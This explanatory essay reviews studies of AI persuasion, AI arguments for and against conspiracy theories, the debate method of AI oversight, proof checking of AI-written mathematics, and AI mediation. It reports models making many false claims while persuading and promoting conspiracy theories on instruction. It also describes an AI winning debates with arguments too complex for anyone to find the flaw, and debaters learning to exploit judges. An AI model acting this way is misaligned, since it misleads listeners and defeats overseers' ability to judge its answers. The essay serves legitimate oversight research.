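Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not, but this share was usually lower when the AI was more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

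When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims added no persuasive power beyond what their number would predict. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly. But they didn't make the models less persuasive either, so a company that trained only for persuasion would have little reason to remove them.

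The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Under those settings, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 per cent of them were inaccurate. The averages across the experiments were 5.6 claims per conversation, with 16 per cent inaccurate. Multiplying these figures gives between six and seven false claims per conversation under the most persuasive settings, compared with an average of about one, and roughly fifteen true claims, compared with about five.

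### AI against skilled human persuaders

Human persuaders also select facts and make mistakes, so it matters how AI compares with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. They compared several leading models with members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions.

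The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
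| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The final lead comes from a comparison within one experiment, while the others pool three, so the rows do not add up to exactly the same figure for AI. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human. None of the 275 people did better than the AI average.

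For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's mind, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. Professional Go players had improved after studying AlphaGo's moves, but debaters who study a chatbot still can't type as fast as it does.

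The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. In the last experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, although the canvassing firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

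Most of the change in opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An effect of about two points is still notable so long after one short chat, and a chatbot could talk to the same person every week, though nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

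### What it means that volume persuades

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

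Hackenburg and colleagues could not say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Both would be fairly sensible reasons to change one's mind. But listeners might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, and the AI would then persuade them without their having weighed its reasons.

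It's also possible that the number of claims isn't the cause. Random assignment determines whom someone talks to but not what the two of them say, as *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out. A curious listener may draw more facts out of a chatbot and also be readier to change her mind. The experiment that slowed the AI down is better evidence because the researchers imposed the limit themselves, but it changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together.

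If volume is the cause, it makes criticism harder, because checking claims takes time. Suppose an AI makes 25 claims and a person makes 5, and one in five of each speaker's claims is false, so the AI makes 5 false claims and the person makes 1. A listener picks two claims at random from each speaker and checks them.

A listener who checks two claims will find 0.4 false ones on average, whether the speaker is the AI or the person. That leaves 4.6 of the AI's false claims undetected, compared with 0.6 of the person's. To get the AI's figure down to 0.6, the listener would have to check 22 of its 25 claims.

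She might instead decide to distrust any speaker she catches in a falsehood. Her chance of catching at least one is 37 per cent with the AI and 40 per cent with the person, so the AI would keep her trust slightly more often, even though it said five times as many false things.

The AI also leaves her with 20 true claims, compared with the person's 4, so she might well be better informed overall. That depends partly on whether the false claims are the ones that decide the question, and partly on whether she can do better than checking claims at random by picking the ones that sound suspicious.

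The evidence is discouraging. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning depends on listeners examining what speakers tell them, but the listeners in these experiments had almost no success in detecting factual errors.

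Software could check all 25 claims, as the researchers' software did. The listener would then need a reason to trust the checker, and it is easier to trust if it points her to evidence she can read.

Because the volume of claims matters, it is also harder to predict how persuasive more capable systems would be. A 294-word reply already takes more than a minute to read, so a faster model could not deliver many more claims unless people read faster or talked for longer. A more capable system would have to become more persuasive mainly by choosing better claims. When limited to human length and speed, the models only matched the best debaters, so they may have considerable room to improve their choice of claims.

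### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Political positions, such as support for a change in tax policy, are mostly not true or false, so it is hard to tell whether people who move towards one have got closer to the truth. Conspiracy theories make a better test because most of the popular ones are false.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true and none as false. The result surprised many psychologists, who had thought such beliefs met emotional needs and so resisted evidence.

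Others later had trouble reproducing some of the paper's exact figures. *Science* issued a warning, which Phelan summarised in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 they released corrected data in which the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 in the original abstract. The average reduction is still about 20 per cent.

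The best reason to believe the result is that other researchers have found it too. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments. Most of the other follow-ups, including Rabb, Levontin and colleagues' *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, share authors with the original.

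Conspiracy theories about something that has just happened are a harder case, because nobody has much evidence either way. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who believed such theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each shooting. Talking to a model about the theory lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with chatting about something else. It also worked better than reading a list of the known facts.

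After the assassination attempt on Trump, the model had few facts to offer, so it relied less on evidence than it had with older conspiracy theories and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. People became less sure that there was a plot, but they did not trust the official explanation more. Nobody yet knew the truth, so suspending judgement was probably the right response, and this change therefore counts as movement towards the truth.

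The conversations affected some later beliefs but not others. People who had discussed the first assassination attempt on Trump with the model were less inclined to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. The conversations about Kirk made no detectable difference to beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later, though they slightly lowered belief in conspiracies in general.

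All these models had instructions to argue against a theory that was probably false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. This model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a gap that could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so the safeguards made no noticeable difference. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent.

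People rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against them, and talking to it raised their trust in AI more. The participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so they may just have liked hearing that they were right to wonder. Even so, an AI that misleads people would not necessarily lose their trust. People who trusted AI more were also easier to persuade in either direction.

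The truth did have some advantages. Changes of mind of 40 points or more were over twice as common when the model argued against the theory. The difference was bigger in what people said they would post online. After people heard the case against a theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for a theory, the share rose by less than 9 points, which could have been chance. People seem more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately believe, perhaps because spreading something false can damage their reputation. If so, public debate may be harder to corrupt than private opinion.

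Telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories to 4.6 points but left its power to argue against them nearly intact, at 11.0. The drop was partly because the model sometimes began collecting facts to support a theory, found that they contradicted it, and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by leaving out the context of true statements or placing them side by side to suggest a link, and a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find little wrong with such a case.

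Three of the newer models in the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points when the researchers told them to promote a theory. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused or argued the opposite, and lowered belief by 14 points. All four were among the leading models of their time, so greater capability alone did not make a model favour the truth.

That result bears on the dispute between Deutsch and Pinker over whether an intelligent system would revise the goals it was given. Something in GPT-5.2's training led it to reject a goal that would have spread falsehoods, which shows that companies can build in some resistance to such goals. But someone at the company still has to decide which claims the model will refuse to defend. That is easy for the flat-Earth theory, but much harder for a theory that most experts reject and a few competent ones support.

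### Whether people come away knowing more

A person could hold the same opinion after a conversation and still understand the issue better, which would be a gain for debate. There is less research on this than on persuasion, but Luettgau and colleagues (2026, cited in Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches.

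*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Users tended to agree that they understood the political landscape better afterwards, with a typical rating of 5 out of 7, and they liked being able to ask about terms they didn't know. But only a test of their knowledge could show whether they did understand it better, because people in the persuasion experiments felt they had learned just as much from false claims.

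How much people learn about politics from a chatbot may depend as much on their own engagement as on what it tells them. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) examined which features of conversations were associated with gains in political knowledge and confidence, and concluded that users' engagement and sense of political competence mattered more than the chatbot's explanations. The evidence is correlational, and people interested in politics would probably learn more than others from a newspaper too. If the finding holds up, though, better explanations from more capable AI would do the least for people who are disengaged from politics or doubt their ability to understand it, even though they need those explanations most.

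### Whether chatbots draw opinion towards the experts

Some people hope that chatbots will improve public opinion even if no one tells them to persuade. Citizens in a democracy have to judge technical questions that most can't follow, and a chatbot could tell each of them what the experts think. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) report hearing this suggestion and argue against it in *Large language models eroding science understanding*.

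They accept part of the case that an AI advocate moves people towards the truth. Models usually repeat mainstream science because it dominates what people write online about technical subjects. If millions of people consult the same few models and believe them, opinion on those subjects should move towards expert consensus. The experiments on conspiracy theories show that people will change their minds when a model presents the evidence, at least when the researchers have told it which side to take.

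They object that a model lacks the judgement that scientists acquire by working with one another, including knowing what not to read. They asked several models to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, of a neutron star with ten times the mass of the sun orbiting a black hole. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 suns. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected a system with a black hole that massive. These were trick questions that only a specialist could have written, and an ordinary citizen would rarely ask anything like them.

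In their main demonstration, which is more worrying, they built two customised versions of ChatGPT. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive of unorthodox science, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to mention the mainstream view. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and the model did not need retraining.

One version dealt with the fine-structure constant, a number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. No accepted theory explains its value. When asked whether a simple mathematical formula gives that value, ordinary ChatGPT answered that no valid formula exists, and two physicists scored the answer 7 and 8 out of 10. Both gave zero to the customised version's answer, which was that several formulas do. The customised version's answers were as fluent and detailed as a real expert's, so a person who didn't know about the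 ten papers would have had little reason to suspect them.

This shows how easily someone can turn a chatbot against expert opinion, not how often it happens. Most people use the standard versions, which don't always give the expert view either. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes a February 2025 test of five popular chatbots, in which two experts judged 49.6 per cent of the answers problematic. The researchers had chosen questions that attract misinformation, and newer models may do better. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. That fits Collins and colleagues' explanation, since the internet has far more poor advice about diet and exercise than careful research.

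Chatbots also tend to flatter their users, which would pull each person back towards what they already thought.

Even if a chatbot always reported expert opinion correctly, people would be taking that opinion on trust, which Mill thought was not enough. A chatbot could do more by explaining why experts believe what they do and what their best critics say. Some users would then end up disagreeing with the experts, and a measure that counted only movement towards the consensus would record this as a failure.

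### From paid conversations to public debate

Most people in these experiments were paid online volunteers. They spent several minutes on a stranger's argument, which few people do with a political message in daily life. In the 2025 study, though, they could have collected their fee after two exchanges and they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversations interesting.

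Outside experiments, people mostly use chatbots for practical help with politics and government. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking up information, writing and dealing with documents made up 89.5 per cent of what users asked for in political conversations. Someone who wants help with a tax form rather than an argument about taxes may still pick up a view from the chatbot's explanation, but the experiments with AI persuaders don't measure that.

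Votes may be harder to shift than opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. That is less than half the typical effect in the British policy experiments, but a shift of that size could still decide a close election if it occurred among enough voters and lasted until polling day.

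All the conversations were in writing, which suits a machine that can produce 294 words in under a second. A speaking AI would have to slow down to a pace people can follow, and would lose much of its advantage in volume. Human persuaders might also do better in person, or with listeners who already knew and trusted them, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion only between strangers.

The main difference between the experiments and open debate is that the experiments had one advocate and no opponent. Only the listener could object, and the listener usually knew less about the subject than the AI did. An opponent with an equally fast model could make as many claims as the first advocate. The outcome might then depend on the quality of the arguments, or the listener might just have twice as much to check.

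Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closest to testing a reply from the other side when they corrected the people they had misled. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims made by the model without safeguards, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. But the correcting model had an advantage, because it came last and the researchers had already told people that the first model had deceived them.

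## Whether people can judge between AIs that argue against each other

People who hear only one AI advocate have little chance of catching its mistakes. In the earlier example, a listener who checks two of an AI's 25 claims at random finds, on average, 0.4 of the five false ones. If a second, equally capable AI argues against the case, it can check all 25 claims and point her to two false ones, so that both her checks find an error.

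The second AI might also try to deceive her by attacking true claims. She would find no errors when she checked those claims, which would give her a reason to distrust the attacker. An opposing AI therefore helps her only if she can tell who is right once someone has shown her where the two AIs disagree.

### How the debate procedure works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei turned this idea into a method for training AI systems on tasks that people can't assess directly. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. If the training worked, the systems would learn to answer honestly, and people could then use their answers without holding a debate every time.

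In the paper's example of choosing a holiday, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. They stop when one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

By then the judge has heard only one line of argument and very little of what matters in choosing a holiday. Irving and colleagues think this is enough if both debaters are strong, because either would have raised a better objection if it had one. They compare the judge to an amateur Go player watching two professionals. She can't evaluate their moves, but she can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. Deutsch claims that people can understand anything that has an explanation. Debate requires less, because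 the judge has to follow only one path through the argument.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true.

"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve problems. The result replaces the human judge with a fast program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, the program can answer only questions it can work out quickly. If one AI supplies evidence, the program can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with a large sudoku. If two AIs argue, it can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer could work out with a moderate amount of memory, however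 long it took. One example is who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly.

In symbols, Alice can win a debate about a question *q* if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

This means she has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has an answer (*x*₂), and so on until the judge *H* accepts her case.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the small question left at the end. Real AI systems and people don't meet these conditions, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The result does show that having a weak judge doesn't necessarily limit debate to easy questions.

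The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 per cent to 88.9 per cent when competing AI systems chose which ones to reveal. Unlike people arguing in words, though, the debaters could not lie about what they revealed.

### One mistake in a thousand steps

Suppose Alice forecasts that a pension fund will still have money in 83 years. Her argument is a calculation with 1,000 monthly steps. Each step takes the previous month's balance, adds contributions and subtracts payments. One step is wrong, and the fund will run out before then. A judge who has time to check one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. Checking 100 steps raises the chance to only 1 in 10.

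If Bob has done the same calculation, he can point to the faulty step, and the judge only has to check that one. Irving and colleagues also describe a way for the debaters to narrow down the dispute. Alice has to state the balance after month 500, halfway through. If Bob accepts that figure, the dispute is about the second half, and if he rejects it, the dispute is about the first. Alice then gives the balance halfway through the disputed part, and they repeat this until one month is left, which the judge checks. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 months, and a million steps would take only twenty. If Bob lies about where the mistake is, he ends up disputing a correct step and loses.

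This works because Bob can calculate the right balance for any month. Now suppose Alice uses 1,000 engineering judgements to argue that a new reactor is safe. One is wrong, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob may have good reason to reject her conclusion, such as leaks at two similar reactors. But when the judge asks him to name the faulty judgement, he can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

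Bob's guess would also fail if Alice's argument had no mistake. The judge therefore sees almost the same debate whether the reactor is safe or not, and Bob's opposition no longer protects her. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. An AI trying to win by any means could exploit it by making arguments so complicated that nobody, including the AI itself, could find the flaw.

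The judge has some reason to distrust long arguments. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. But some long arguments are necessary, such as safety cases for reactors, and if she rejected every long argument she would also reject many sound ones.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. One AI breaks its claim into parts, and its opponent gives a probability for each part instead of finding the false one. The honest side can then win without much more computing than the dishonest side, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Alice's safety case seems to fail this condition. If the chance that each step is right rose from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, the chance that the whole argument is right would rise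 from 37 to 90 per cent, and few engineers could say which figure was closer to the truth.

### What happened when people judged

The early experiments put judges at a disadvantage by hiding a text from them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), two people who could read a short story argued for different answers to a question about it, and could show short quotations to a judge who had not read it. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates, compared with 74 per cent of sessions with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

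An earlier test with debates of only one or two rounds had found no benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) reports that Michael and colleagues attributed the difference partly to their judges being able to ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they liked. Their judges also couldn't see the story at all, whereas the earlier judges could read it for a limited time.

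In 2024 Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they answered without the story or any help. For a weaker model acting as judge, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues studied AI advocates with no opponent, the more persuasive ones usually made less accurate claims. Having an opponent probably explains much of this difference, but Khan's judges were also helped by software that marked which quotations really came from the story.

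Quotations are less useful when the judge has already seen everything the debaters have. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate under this condition, with AI models as judges and subjects that included mathematics and logic. The judges were still more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, but they weren't consistently more accurate than when they answered alone.

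For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them would know well, such as supersonic aircraft. The participants had no hidden text to rely on. Roughly half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for one statement each, and the participant chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

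People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. The opponent helped, but 57.6 per cent is only modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In another condition, people answered a related question after the debate and got 58.4 per cent right, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

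People had some sense of when their judgements were reliable. Those who judged after a debate, either alone or before a group discussion, were right 74 per cent of the time when they put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining several people's votes also helped. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

After reading the debate, people discussed it in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, but this did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Discussion had produced large gains on the Wason card problem, where one member could prove the answer to the rest. In these groups, nobody knew much beyond what the two AIs had told them.

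### When the judge is another model

Companies would like to use models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues ran the same debates before several models that are weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tests:

| Judge | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) | Larger than chance variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | Yes |
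| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from debate than people did. But with debate, the smallest model in the table went from mostly correct answers to no better than chance, even though one of the two debaters argued for the correct answer.

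Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to start from a true or a false belief, then put them in panels. In three-member panels made of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 17.7 per cent of the time. In seven-member panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. This fits Popper's view that people learn more from a discussion when their backgrounds differ. It is also a reason to avoid using one company's model for both the debaters and the judge, since copies of a model may all miss the same objection.

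Models that learn to win debates may also learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of training models through debate. Wells and colleagues found that it improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

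More capable debaters could find better objections but also hide mistakes more skilfully. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system improved. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and an ordinary person on supersonic aircraft is already large, but nobody has tested judges against a system that could out-argue every human expert.

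### Opposing AIs on political questions

Few experiments have had two AIs argue opposite sides of a political question before ordinary people. The closest is a 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues, in which AIs debated disputed factual claims about Covid-19 in front of people with mainstream or sceptical views. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser, and those with mainstream views improved most. Covid-19 is a political subject in many countries, but these claims had answers that the researchers could look up.

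*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) had participants debate political issues against a single AI. Some defended their own position while the AI argued against it, and others argued against their own position while the AI defended it. Defending their own position reduced participants' hostility towards the other side by about a fifth of a standard deviation more than arguing against it did, and brought opinions closer together by a similar margin. People who feel less hostile towards their opponents may listen to them more, but they could still learn nothing about the issue.

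Real campaigns also differ from the experiments in that the two sides are seldom equal. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with access to the most capable AI could beat a rival that has the better case. They also note that campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps such as WhatsApp. A party that reaches each voter privately avoids the criticism that debate depends on, because its opponents can't answer claims they never see. A public record of what campaign chatbots tell people would make some of that criticism possible again.

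The procedure also gives debaters no reason to learn from each other. In the game Irving and colleagues designed, a debater who abandons its answer for a better one loses, which they acknowledge is unlike human discussion. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two models that really disagree look for the truth together while a weaker judge consults them. That is closer to what Popper hoped for, but models working toward agreement have less reason to expose each other's mistakes.

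### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody needs an opponent to find a false step. Lean is a language for writing statements and proofs so precisely that a program can confirm that each line follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. A reader who trusts the program can accept the theorem without following the proof, but she still has to understand what the theorem says.

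OpenAI's October 2026 release was a large test of this arrangement. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, then published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that experts can take years to review one long technical paper. They can skip most of that work for the results with a sound Lean proof.

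Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of OpenAI's main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but that some of the remaining proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Another mathematician, Kevin Buzzard, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

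The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI revised fourteen more. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit.

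Lee also describes something close to an informal debate between AIs. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the paper can't tell which OpenAI model is right. A Lean proof would settle whether the result is true, without anyone having to judge which model's argument was better.

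Even a proof that Lean accepts may not prove what people think it does. If someone translating a claim into Lean declares two quantities to be natural numbers, Lean evaluates 3 minus 5 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A careless translation can turn a hard claim into an easy one that looks the same. Models now do much of this translation. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no computer could do it reliably in general, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve.

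Hansen's examples include OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, where the Lean proof does not match the written one. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that a team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. The mismatch doesn't show that either proof is wrong, but it means the Lean proof can't be used to verify the written one. An opposing AI might help by pointing to the line where the two differ, because a mathematician could compare two short passages much faster than she could referee the paper.

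There was also a dispute about whether the proof answered the right question. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Lean can confirm that a statement is true, but mathematicians have to decide whether it is the one they cared about.

A checker also doesn't test whether a result is new. Scientific American reports that the key step in another recent OpenAI result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which the company's announcement seemed to overlook. Even reading a proof may not show mathematicians why the theorem is true. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct, but that James Maynard of Oxford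 said extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult.

### Why moral and political questions have no such checker

Lean works because mathematicians largely agree on axioms and on what counts as a valid step. By contrast, a dispute over raising the pension age from 66 to 69 is only partly about facts, such as how much money the change would save and how many people in their late sixties can still do physical work. Opposing AIs could narrow these factual disagreements to a table or a survey that somebody can look up. Forecasts are harder to settle because nobody can check them for years, but the AIs could at least identify the assumption that makes their forecasts differ.

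Even if both sides agree on every figure, they may still disagree about whether it's fair to make a roofer who started work at 16 wait until the same age for a pension as a solicitor who started at 25. One citizen cares most about treating everyone of the same age alike, and another about how many years each person has worked. Neither has made a mistake that an opponent could point to, as Bob could point to a wrong month in the pension calculation. Some philosophers think such questions have true answers, but they have no agreed method for finding them.

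Debate can still correct people on moral questions. An opponent might mention a group that a citizen had forgotten, or show that her view of pensions conflicts with her view of disability benefits. But she could remove the conflict by changing either view, and logic alone doesn't determine which. If someone wrote a moral argument in the proof checker Lean, Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but opponents would then reject a premise.

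This is also a problem for training, because the debate procedure rewards whatever convinces the judge. In mathematics, researchers can use Lean to check whether a convincing argument was also correct. On the pension age, they couldn't tell whether the debaters had become wiser or only better at appealing to the judge's prejudices. Irving and colleagues left moral questions with biased judges to future tests, and it is hard to see how anyone would score those tests. Carro and colleagues knew the right answers beforehand, so they could report that 57.6 per cent of people were right. A similar experiment on the pension age would have to measure something else, such as whether people could afterwards state the opposing case in a way its supporters accepted.

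## Whether AI mediators improve deliberation between people

A town's residents can't use a proof checker to settle whether to close the high street to cars, so they have to decide while they still disagree. An AI mediator could help by collecting their views, explaining each side to the other and drafting a text that most of them can accept. Because a mediator doesn't argue for a side, it succeeds if people come to understand one another's reasons and make better decisions, but researchers have found it much easier to measure whether people like the text.

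### Why large groups struggle to deliberate

The political scientist James Fishkin described a trilemma in democratic reform. Reformers want as many people as possible to take part, every voice to count equally, and everyone to think seriously about the question, but these goals are hard to achieve together. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) apply this trilemma to familiar methods. A large-scale vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but voters need not discuss anything. An online forum can be open to all and full of argument, but organised groups may dominate it. Fishkin's deliberative polls give a representative sample of citizens balanced information and time to discuss it, but are hard to extend to large groups.

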